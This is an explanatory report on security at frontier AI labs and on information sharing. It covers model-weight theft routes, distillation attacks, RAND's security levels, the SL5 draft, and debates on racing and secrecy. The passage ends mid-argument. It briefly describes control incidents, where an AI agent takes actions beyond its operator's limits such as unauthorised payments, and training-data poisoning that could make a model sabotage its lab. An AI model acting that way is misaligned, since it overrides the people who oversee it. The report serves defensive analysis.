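# Why the best policies for AI security and information sharing are hard to adopt

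## What AI labs must protect and what they could share

AI security is the protection of AI models, and the knowledge used to build them, against theft, misuse and sabotage. It mainly concerns the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Information sharing means that these labs and their governments tell each other what they learn about attacks, failures and dangerous abilities. Many experts want much more of both than labs and governments deliver. The adoption gap is the difference between what these experts recommend on the merits and what happens in practice. Understanding why it exists first requires knowing what a lab holds, who might want it, and what the lab would give up by sharing information.

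### What a thief can take

The most obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine what the model does. Anyone who copies them can run the model. The research organisation RAND concentrated on weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) because they are the end product of a lab's spending on data, chips and engineering. A thief avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief pays only to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief can also strip out the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, as Thiergart noted in *Security* (2025), a talk on protecting data centres.

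RAND counts 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Some are simple, such as exploiting unpatched software or a leaked password. Others involve bribed employees, tampered equipment or, in the extreme case, an armed break-in. A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer costs $180. Many of these routes are independent, so hardening its software does not protect a lab against a bribed engineer.

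The defender does have one advantage in that the weights are a single digital object, terabytes in size. A lab can keep every copy on a few guarded servers and limit how fast data may leave them. A two-terabyte file (an invented but plausible size) would take about 23 days to leave through a connection capped at one megabyte per second, giving the lab time to notice. The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about such caps. Some thought they were incredibly useful and cheap, while others thought they were useless and would be ruinous to legitimate work.

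Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how used to build models, offer no such advantage. They include a model's architecture, methods for cleaning training data, and tricks that make a finished model cheaper to run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a sequel to the RAND report, describes how the same training recipe can exist in code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories, and a thief needs only one of these. Some of the most valuable insights are also the shortest. Experts at the RAND workshop behind the study thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the architecture under today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The study therefore adds routes that hardly matter for a file of several terabytes, such as a stranger who draws an employee out in conversation,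 a camera pointed at a screen, or a former employee who remembers the idea.

Researchers need a lab's insights to do their jobs, so the lab cannot lock those insights in a server room. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means telling people only what their tasks require. This slows research, since good ideas often come from combining what different teams know.

Weights and insights also differ in their value to a thief. Stolen weights provide a working model immediately, while a stolen insight helps improve current and future models, but only if the thief already has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A thief with those resources can gain a lot from better algorithms. Between 2012 and 2023, according to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

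Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Labs do it to their own models all the time to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how competitors do it illicitly. A competitor opens many accounts under false pretences, often through resellers, and sends the model large numbers of prompts aimed at one ability, such as coding. It then trains its own model on the answers. Each prompt looks innocent on its own, but the same request arriving in tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts is a sign of an attack. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges in campaigns that it attributed to three Chinese labs. The competitor gets an imitation of some of the model's abilities, but not its weights or the recipe. Guarding the servers doesn't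 prevent this, because the competitor doesn't need to break in to get the outputs, which the lab sells.

### RAND's five security levels

How well a lab should guard all this depends on which attackers it expects. RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that a system at each level can probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
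| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but starts with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state intelligence services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
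| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Moving from SL3 to SL4 means defending against states as well as criminals. RAND estimates that each of the top cyber powers can run more than 100 attacks of the SL4 kind a year. It describes SL5 more cautiously, as a level at which a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. In 2024, RAND judged that no lab could yet reach SL5 and that labs would probably need help from the national security agencies to do so.

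Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same scale to insights, so a lab could, for example, score SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its insights. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier labs were between SL2 and SL3. Neither RAND study recommends a level for labs to aim for. Both work out what it would take to stop a given attacker, but not whether doing so is worth the cost.

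### Whom a lab could tell

Some of what a lab knows would do more good outside its walls. It could tell other labs, and it could tell the government. Most of the leading Western labs are American, and four parts of the US government recur in their dealings:

- The Commerce Department contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, and within NIST the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models by agreement with the labs. In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); its budget is $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).
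- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian agency that takes reports of cyberattacks and helps companies respond to them.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, which gives it an unusually good view of what foreign states are attempting.
- The White House sets policy for all of these. In autumn 2026 it ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and it set up a four-member Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on the subject, as reported in Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*.

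Labs can talk to these bodies in two ways. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated authority. Sharing depends on goodwill and habit, while reporting can be a legal duty.

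### What is worth sharing, and what the sharer risks

Threat intelligence is information about who is attacking, how they do it and what signs of intrusion they leave. Sharing it most helps the labs that the same attacker will try next. Anthropic passes technical indicators of distillation to other labs, cloud providers and authorities. In return, partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms helped it work out who was responsible. But a lab that shares threat intelligence admits that it was attacked, perhaps successfully. It also reveals what it can detect, and if the attackers find out, they will change their methods.

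Timing makes it hard to share software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker in. Labs rely on much of the same open-source code, so a flaw that one lab finds probably also exists in the systems of other labs and thousands of other companies. But until everyone has installed the repair, a warning also shows attackers how to get in. When Heartbleed, a bug in software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, was disclosed in 2014, many systems stayed open to attack long after a repair was available. A lab that reports a flaw in its own product exposes its customers to the same risk.

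In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices that distinguish ordinary cyber incidents, in which somebody attacks a lab's systems, from control incidents, in which the AI system itself causes the trouble. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a control incident is a significant action that nobody instructed an AI agent to take and that breaks its operator's limits, such as an unauthorised payment. Actions that an outsider tricked the agent into taking do not count. The agencies also define a near-miss, an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one. They ask labs to report both control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The public and other labs that run similar agents would learn from these reports,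 but a lab that files one gives plaintiffs, journalists and regulators material they could use against it. Labs have even more reason to keep quiet about a near-miss, because there is no victim who might reveal it.

Test results show what a model can do, for example whether it can help a novice make a chemical weapon, and whether its safeguards hold. Sharing them gives governments early warning of risks. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that by May 2026 CAISI had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic that let it examine models before their release. Under such agreements, a lab shows outsiders an unreleased product, and they may find something that delays its launch. Sharing can also make the tests less useful. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale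 AI, which builds tests with CAISI, said that models learn and "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so that a high score stops meaning much. Labs and governments can therefore share scores more freely than test questions.

Safety research, meaning methods for making models behave as their makers intend, is sometimes easy to share, since everyone is better off if a rival's model is safe. But a safety method may also be an algorithmic insight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and made language models both better behaved and far more useful. They write that anyone who had stolen the core of it before publication would have had an advantage that compounded with every later generation of models. A lab with a discovery like that has good reasons both to publish it and to keep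 it secret.

### Three meanings of "best policy"

The "best policy" for AI labs can mean three things. The technically best policy gives the most protection against a specified attacker, regardless of its drawbacks. RAND's security levels are an example. The jointly best policy is the one that everyone affected, including customers and the public, would choose after weighing the drawbacks, if they could agree on it and hold each other to it. The best policy for a single actor who cannot rely on the others is the one that serves that actor best, given what the others will probably do.

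*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written with security staff from several labs, recommends that a lab's training cluster, the linked chips on which it builds its models, have no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The machines that hold the model weights would form closed enclaves, each within a single building, and any large transfer between enclaves would travel on encrypted drives. On technical grounds, this is the best policy against a determined state because it removes most of the ways to break in remotely. The draft acknowledges that these rules may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and it raises the possibility of synchronising the sites once a day by physical delivery.

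Suppose, with invented numbers, that isolation delays a lab by four months and that the lab has one equal rival. If both isolate, neither falls behind, but everyone waits four months longer for any benefits from the models. The two labs and the public might then settle on something narrower, such as both labs isolating only the clusters that train the most dangerous models, starting on the same day. The draft leans this way. Its aim is for labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, not to operate at that level now.

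But a lab that must decide alone has a reason to stay connected. If it isolates and its rival does not, it falls four months behind, and a foreign intelligence service can still steal a comparable model from the rival. If the rival isolates, the lab gets four months ahead by staying connected. Unless it fears theft more than it values those four months, its best policy is to stay connected whatever its rival does, and to buy the cheaper protections that do not slow its researchers down.

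## How far lab security falls short of what is recommended

Former US security officials and many specialists want frontier labs to be able to keep out the best state intelligence services, which means reaching SL4 or SL5 on RAND's scale. OpenAI and Anthropic are probably at or just below SL3. The steps above SL3 are larger than the ones below it, because a company can reach SL3 and still look like an ordinary technology company, while SL4 and SL5 require different buildings, different chips and some powers that only governments have.

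### How RAND worked out what each level requires

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier labs and six government security specialists. It found that the vast majority of the 38 ways to steal weights had been used in real attacks. The experts then scored each method from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, based on how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with only basic defences.

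These scores helped to place each defence at the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks. For example, eight of the 38 methods were probably beyond criminal syndicates and less capable attackers but feasible for states, so a lab needs defences against those eight only from SL4 upwards. The result is a checklist for each level that includes everything on the lists for lower levels.

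| Level | Some of the measures on RAND's list |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Multifactor login; regular software updates; encryption of the weights where practical; internal security reviews |
| SL2 | Weights on servers only, never on employees' own machines; hardware security keys; reviews by outsiders; rewards for people who report flaws |
| SL3 | Access to the weights only through software that makes copying hard; approval by several people for sensitive actions; a programme against disloyal employees; two independent layers of defence; mock attacks by an elite outside team that knows the system's design |
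| SL4 | Isolated storage for the weights; hardware that caps how fast data can leave; a ban on other devices near the machines; chips that protect data even while computing with it, where such chips exist |

The checklists rest on expert judgement. RAND calls its scores a rough centre of opinion, and the experts agreed much more about what amateurs and criminals could do than about what states could do. For example, opinions differed widely on how feasible it is to read secrets from the signals a computer gives off as it runs. The checklists are therefore more reliable for the security levels that labs have roughly reached than for the levels they would need next.

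RAND's account of state attackers helps explain why it thought labs would need government help to reach SL5. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 alone. A state that has already built a hacking tool can reuse it against a lab at little extra cost, so a lab may not be safe just because an attack would be expensive to develop from scratch. Some senior security experts did not know of certain state tools, or thought them impossible. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they know about never become public.

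A lab can hardly design defences against attack methods it has never heard of, and intelligence agencies know more of these methods than anyone else. But even their help would not guarantee success, since several US intelligence agencies are among RAND's examples of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

### What SL5 would require

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues focuses on measures that a lab must begin years in advance. The standard would cut the training cluster off from outside networks and require changes to a lab's buildings, chips and staff. They aim to make SL5 available to labs by 2028 or 2029. The draft's contributors, who include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, do not necessarily endorse all of it.

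The buildings would follow the US government's rules for rooms where officials handle intelligence secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling would form an unbroken barrier that blocks sound and radio signals. The buildings would have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes required them. People would enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, and at least two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times. The racks holding the most sensitive models would need their own shielding.

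AI chips need to prove their identity, run only approved code and block the host computer from reading their memory, so that a hacker who has taken over the rest of the machine still can't read the weights. Chip designers have to build in these features before a design goes to the factory, so labs must request them years before they buy the chips. Current chips don't fully meet these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection depends on the host computer's main processor, and commercial suppliers do not try to defend against physical attacks.

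The draft sorts staff into five tiers according to how much they could steal or damage. Everyone would fill in a background form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the lab would repeat its checks every 13 to 18 months. People in the higher tiers would also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and the top tier would face restrictions even after leaving. But a private employer can consult only the sources the law allows, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough to catch a foreign agent. They suggest that the government could help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.

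One part of SL5 depends on research that nobody has yet done. An attacker can hide harmful material in the data a lab uses to train its models, and the finished model might then sabotage the lab's work. The draft requires labs to quarantine and screen all outside data. It also states that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers, so a lab would still have this gap even with unlimited money and full government support.

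Under SL5, researchers also could not write and run code interactively on the machines that hold the weights, because every program would first need testing and a digital signature. A lab could not sell access over the internet to a model that it kept on the isolated network. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a lab close to automating its own AI research. Such a lab would earn less of its money from customers and more from what its models discover internally, so it would lose less income from isolation than a lab would today.

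### Why data centres are hard to retrofit

A lab can switch to SL5 within six months, as the draft intends, only if suitable buildings already exist. In April 2025 TIME reported on a study by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. They spent a year on the research and visited a large technology company's data centre with former special forces members who specialise in cyberespionage. They concluded that all the leading AI data centres at the time were vulnerable to theft and sabotage, and thought those under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project, probably were too. Edouard Harris warned that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" because nobody could bring them up to the necessary standard.

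The draft SL5 standard helps explain why. A shield must stay intact wherever a pipe, cable or air duct passes through it, which is much easier to arrange before the walls go up. The outer layers of protection, such as fences and guarded zones, affect the choice of site and the layout of the buildings. Adding all this to a finished data centre would probably mean shutting down expensive chips while builders opened the walls, and it would not fix a poor location.

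The supply of parts is another obstacle. According to the Gladstone study, many critical data centre components come mostly or only from China, and buyers often wait years for them. An owner who stops trusting a generator or transformer therefore cannot replace it quickly. Dependence on China also makes sabotage more damaging. The Harris brothers described one attack that would cost about $20,000 and could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. They expected China to delay the replacement parts, especially if it thought the United States was close to a decisive lead in AI.

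Outsiders can't check the $20,000 attack, because Gladstone removed the details from the public version. The argument about buildings is stronger, since it follows from the construction rules. How many sites it affects depends on what a lab wants to protect. Under the SL5 draft, a lab that worries only about theft of weights and encryption keys may need different building rules from one that also worries about sabotage or theft of algorithmic insights.

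### Why insights are harder to contain than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain a lab's insights, many of which need little technical skill. The experts they consulted rated human approaches, such as getting an employee to talk, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Insights sometimes leak without an attacker, as when a researcher gives away too much in a conference talk.

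A lab can't protect its insights well without also protecting its weights, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can work out some of the techniques behind it. Protecting insights also requires the lab to classify its documents, divide up its networks and restrict who knows what. A lab that falls short of SL3 for its weights therefore probably falls short of it for its insights too.

Higher security levels also burden more people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most frontier labs may already follow the basic practices of the two lowest levels. At the two highest, researchers would work in isolated, shielded facilities, and the lab would restrict their travel and communications. The lab would have to apply these rules to almost all its researchers, including those competitors most want to hire. Some of the measures may be impossible without government help.

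### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, according to Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify the claim, and neither company immediately answered it.

Two former officials spoke on the record, according to The Free Press Journal (2026). Brianna Rosen, who served on the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, said that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She added that even SL3 was well below what a lab needs against a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the labs could do much more and that the government should require it. Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and stressed that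 governments and companies needed to keep working together.

Anthropic's own documents also suggest that lab security falls short of what is recommended. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is different from RAND's SL3. ASL-3 is meant to stop most criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies from stealing weights. It does not cover attacks by state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or by about ten other groups with similar resources.

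ASL-3 also leaves out "sophisticated insiders", a term Anthropic applies to insiders who have standing access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. These are the people best placed to steal the weights. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop disloyal employees, so Anthropic's target is lower than SL3 in this respect, which fits Rosen's description. Until May 2025, the exclusion covered only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic (2026) lists the change in its policy log as a minor revision.

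According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, its security programme has more than 100 controls, and the February report describes ten of them. Staff log in with hardware keys, which RAND expects at SL2, and a second employee must approve access to the weights, which RAND expects at SL3. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems. This resembles a measure on RAND's SL4 list, although RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit and Anthropic describes network-level restrictions. Each RAND level includes the requirements of all lower levels, so a lab can have parts of SL4 in place and still miss SL3.

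Anthropic published a second risk report in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the 186-page document, the company again put sophisticated insiders and advanced state attackers out of scope. It stated that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet meet that bar. It also expected the task to get harder, for three reasons:

- Labs keep adding computing power from new providers, some of which have weaker security than others.
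- AI models are improving faster than defences, which helps skilled attackers.
- As labs check their customers more strictly and make distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes a more attractive way to get the same abilities.

The point about new providers bears on an older dispute about the cloud companies that host Anthropic's weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that weights can be no safer than the provider that hosts them. It interprets Anthropic's policy as a promise to withstand corporate spies even at those providers, and concludes that the company is probably breaking it. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, responded with a note that the post's author was unsure how to interpret. The general point about hosting is hard to dispute, but whether Anthropic broke a promise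 depends on how one reads its policy and on how secure the providers are, which the post infers without testing it.

The December ratings cover only OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's statement about all frontier developers also covers Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but Anthropic has no inside knowledge of its competitors' defences, and its own shortfall looks less serious if everyone shares it. Its admission about its own security is more convincing, because a company that asks customers to trust it with their data has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

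### Measurements and estimates

Little of the public evidence on lab security comes from measuring it. RAND's security levels depend on which attackers a lab could stop, so the only direct test is an attack. A lab can approximate one at SL3 by hiring an elite team to try to break in, but nobody can stage a realistic test at SL5, because it would have to match a leading state's top-priority operation.

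An auditor can more easily check whether a lab has the measures on RAND's lists, but RAND offers the lists as a starting point and warns that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A lab could have every measure and still have configured one of them badly. Outsiders can learn from Anthropic's reports which controls exist, but not how well they work. In August the company blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls it described, without identifying which six. It had good reason to, because a list of weak points would help thieves.

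The ratings are estimates by people with some inside knowledge. Thiergart's informal guess in May 2025, that most frontier labs were between SL2 and SL3, is close to what the Financial Times heard 19 months later. This agreement is some evidence that the estimates are right, but the field is small and the sources may have drawn on the same conversations. Security may also have improved between the two estimates, which are too coarse to show progress within a level.

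Former insiders can describe particular weaknesses, but their knowledge soon goes out of date. One former OpenAI researcher told the Harris brothers about two flaws that could let a state steal weights, one of which stayed unfixed for months after someone reported it on the company's internal chat system. OpenAI answered that the claims appeared outdated and did not reflect its current practices. Other researchers told the brothers that security at frontier labs had improved somewhat over the previous year but was still completely inadequate against states.

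### How few thefts are publicly known

In 2024 RAND knew of one case, or arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. RAND calls these cases leaks and does not attribute either to a foreign state. The Harris brothers heard of another incident, in which attackers stole intellectual property from a leading US technology company's AI data centre. TIME did not name the company or report whether the thieves took any weights.

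This short list is weak evidence that the danger is exaggerated, because states could have stolen weights without the public learning of it. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may notice nothing. RAND notes that most state-backed intruders remain in a system for years before being discovered, and that counting only known attacks would systematically underestimate the threat. A lab that discovered a theft would also have commercial reasons to keep it quiet.

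The short list of known thefts could therefore mean that very few have happened or that many have gone undetected. A lab deciding whether SL4 is worthwhile knows roughly how much money and time the extra security would take, but it has almost no record of losses to compare with that.

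## Whether the strictest security is the best policy

Labs deserve blame for missing SL4 and SL5 only if reaching those levels would do more good than harm. Supporters cite what a thief could do with a very capable model and what a lab could do with a lead that nobody can steal. Critics doubt that the protection would work, and some think it would make other dangers worse.

### The case for very strong security

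Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for strict security in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected that within a few years labs would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work humans do, and then use it to automate AI research. He argued that if China then stole an automated AI researcher, it could speed up its own research the same way, and the American lead would vanish.

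Aschenbrenner values a lead partly because it leaves time for caution. A country that is one or two years ahead can stop to examine a worrying model. A single theft can cut that lead to one or two months, and a rival may then overtake the country while it examines the model.

Theft also removes most safeguards. A lab can monitor how customers use its model and close the accounts of those who misuse it, but it can't do either with a copy on someone else's machines. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of open-weight models, which anyone can download, but potentially without any of the mitigations. Brundage argues more broadly in *Why Security Comes First* that nobody can govern a technology that can't be kept in one place.

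Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, also thinks that security has to start early. Secure chips and data centres take longer to build than the next model, whereas AI may later help to speed up safety research. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo therefore proposes that the United States develop the tools for SL5 without necessarily using them all at once. The first sites would be small pilot data centres that would run models but not train them. In an emergency, they could also house a model that was found after training to need protection. Full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars.

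Protecting a leading developer's lead can give it time to be cautious, but the developer still has to choose to use that time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, described a future in which developers pause at the last minute to make their AI safe. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he called this a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for. The leader may also have rivals at home, and Brundage wrote in early 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. Keeping Chinese spies out would not give an American lab time to slow down if another American lab was right behind it.

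### Whether state-proof security would work, and what it would slow down

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage replies to people who think labs can't keep states out, or can't do so without giving up too much. He concedes they have good evidence. Chinese hackers took millions of security clearance applications from the US government, and Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's heavily protected uranium plant at Natanz. One security expert told Aschenbrenner that even after a crash programme by a private lab, China could probably still steal the weights if it made this its top priority, and that getting the chance of theft below 10 per cent would more or less require a government project.

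Security strong enough to keep out state hackers would also slow researchers down considerably. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that people in the field badly underestimate this effect. Researchers would wait for approval before running experiments, and they would hear about fewer of their colleagues' results. Safety research might suffer most, because much of it consists of probing the newest model for misbehaviour, and strict security limits who can do that. The post still argues that labs should accept these drawbacks.

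Aschenbrenner argues that the United States would be better off making progress at 90 per cent of full speed and keeping the results than going at full speed and having everything stolen. But this assumes that the slowdown is small and the protection almost complete. A lab at 90 per cent of full speed loses about five weeks of its lead each year to a rival at full speed. At half speed, which Brundage gives as an example of a slowdown no company could accept, it loses six months a year. Both figures are illustrations, so the argument depends on a slowdown that nobody in this debate has measured.

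Brundage proposes protecting fewer things. Model weights suit this approach because the file is large and almost nobody needs to handle it. Researchers and customers can send requests to a model and read its answers without having a copy of the weights. Engineers could therefore design data centres to let only certain kinds of requests and answers through, up to a daily limit. Brundage compares weights to the master keys behind the internet's encryption, which companies guard successfully even though billions of people rely on them.

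*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives another reason for optimism. A server that runs a language model handles predictable traffic, mainly text, so unusual data should stand out. But customers send it an enormous number of requests a day, and a thief could hide pieces of the weights in the many answers. The paper excludes physical theft and theft through employees' laptops, so this reason for optimism applies only to some of the routes a state could use.

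The comparison with master keys is also imperfect, because a key fits in one small device while a large model runs on many chips at once. Brundage acknowledges that the chip features meant to protect a model's weights while it runs do not yet work at that scale. He wants governments and philanthropists to help pay for better features and for published designs that many labs could use.

Brundage's goal is to make stealing a model much more expensive than training it again. This gets harder as training costs rise. Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Natanz, reportedly cost around a billion dollars, and he expected training runs to cost more than that soon. A state might then find an attack of that size worthwhile for a single model.

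Brundage and Aschenbrenner disagree about how practical it is to protect algorithmic insights. Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of them would cost too much, since they leak so easily. Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people at a lab need to know the key details of any one breakthrough, so the lab could vet and monitor them closely. He points to trading firms that keep their methods secret even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation. But those firms mainly have to worry about competitors, whereas a lab would have to resist a state that can bribe or threaten its staff.

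Imperfect security is still useful because it can limit how many groups are able to steal a model. *Implications of the AI security gap* points out that this number matters, since a state that steals a model has its own reasons to keep it from terrorists. It also warns that sabotage may remain easier than theft, because a lab can restrict what leaves its network but has to bring in large amounts of training data.

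### Whether secure weights encourage racing

*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that better security could make things worse. Few would pay to train a model that anyone could steal, because it would bring little profit or military advantage. But if models were impossible to steal, the first country or company to reach AGI could dominate the others, so all of them would have a strong reason to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that the threat of theft and cyberattacks can discourage a leader from rushing ahead, although it accepts that better defences might remove this restraint.

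An example with invented numbers shows how security can encourage both racing and caution. Suppose that two countries are racing to build a model, and that if the winner's model is stolen, the two end up equal. Let V be the value of being the only country with the model, and q the chance that the other country steals it. The expected advantage of winning is (1 − q)V. Better security that cuts q from 0.8 to 0.2 raises this advantage from 0.2V to 0.8V.

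If V is $100 billion, the expected advantage of winning rises from $20 billion to $80 billion. A project that makes a country 10 percentage points more likely to win is then worth $8 billion instead of $2 billion. The country therefore has reason to fund projects it would have rejected when theft was likely.

But strong security also makes the winner more likely to keep its lead. Suppose the winner is six months ahead and theft would wipe out the whole lead. If weak security has a 20% chance of preventing theft and strong security has an 80% chance, the winner can expect to keep 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months with weak security and 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 months with strong security. It could spend that time testing its models or negotiating with its rival.

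More intense racing can cancel this gain. The loser may finish closer behind, or the winner may be too frightened to slow down. Suppose the lead shrinks to three months and the winner now spends only half of what it keeps on caution. The expected time for caution is then 0.8 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.2 months, the same as with weak security. If racing has less effect than this, security leaves more time for caution at the end, although both countries may have skipped more tests along the way.

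Which effect matters more depends partly on whether the countries could race any harder. If the supply of chips and electricity already limits them, a bigger prize changes little. *Hot Take* raises the puzzle of why investors gave OpenAI $40 billion to build AGI when states could almost certainly steal its models. Perhaps they expect to earn money from customers, few of whom would switch to a copy run by a foreign intelligence service. If so, better security would do little to increase private investment. Governments might respond more strongly, because they care about military advantage.

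The effect of security also depends on how equal a theft would leave the two sides. A thief with few chips could not run many copies of the model or quickly train a better one. The winner would then keep much of its lead after a theft, and security would have less effect on both racing and caution. A country can also learn from a theft how far its rival has got, which may slow the race or speed it up.

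The timing of strict security further weakens the racing argument. Aschenbrenner expects the US government to impose it eventually, perhaps only when superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is close. If he is right, superintelligence will be well guarded anyway, and tightening security earlier mainly stops rivals from copying the models that lead up to it.

Nobody knows the real value of q, because a theft of weights can go undetected. The racing argument also concerns rivals who want to win. *Hot Take* accepts that the case for security is much stronger against terrorists and criminals who want to misuse a model.

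### Whether secrecy hides danger and concentrates power

Strict security can keep out people who would notice a lab's mistakes. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo guesses that labs typically announce a new ability three to nine months after developing it, and expects them to keep AGI secret for longer. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether it was safe, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Those executives and officials could also use the AI to take power or to avoid answering for their earlier decisions.

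Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make rivals race harder. He now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway, and China to find out what American labs are doing. The Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

His compromise is to guard the weights and publish much of the rest. A lab would report how well its best internal models perform and publish a safety case, a document explaining why it thinks they are not dangerous. It would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally. This largely addresses the worry about hidden mistakes, because outsiders can test a model without a copy of it.

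Wide outside scrutiny does not fit easily with the strictest security. Under the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, outsiders could not reach the most sensitive models over the internet. Ten thousand outside accounts would also give a competitor more chances to distil the model. A lab would have to decide for each model whether isolation mattered more than wide scrutiny, or invite fewer researchers to work on site.

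Publishing test results does less to spread power. Kokotajlo accepts that the same small group would make the decisions, although the public could object sooner. Nevo's full-scale data centres would belong to the government, which could gain more control over the models inside. But poor security is a bad way to spread power, because the model goes to whoever is best at stealing it.

### Whether openness helps defenders

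Computer security experts have long distrusted secrecy as a defence. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy learned how it worked. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply this reasoning to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They accept that hiding the design of a well-built system can make an attack harder, but argue that relying on secrecy is a mistake because honest researchers then can't find the flaws and get them repaired.

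Park and Park (2026) used game theory to test this view in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*. Their simplest model has two hackers and two systems. A good hacker reports flaws so that someone can repair them, while a bad hacker exploits or sells them. Examining the open system is free, while examining the closed one costs k. Each hacker chooses one system, and the first to find a flaw in it wins a reward. Bad hackers get a larger reward because selling or exploiting a flaw usually pays much better than reporting it.

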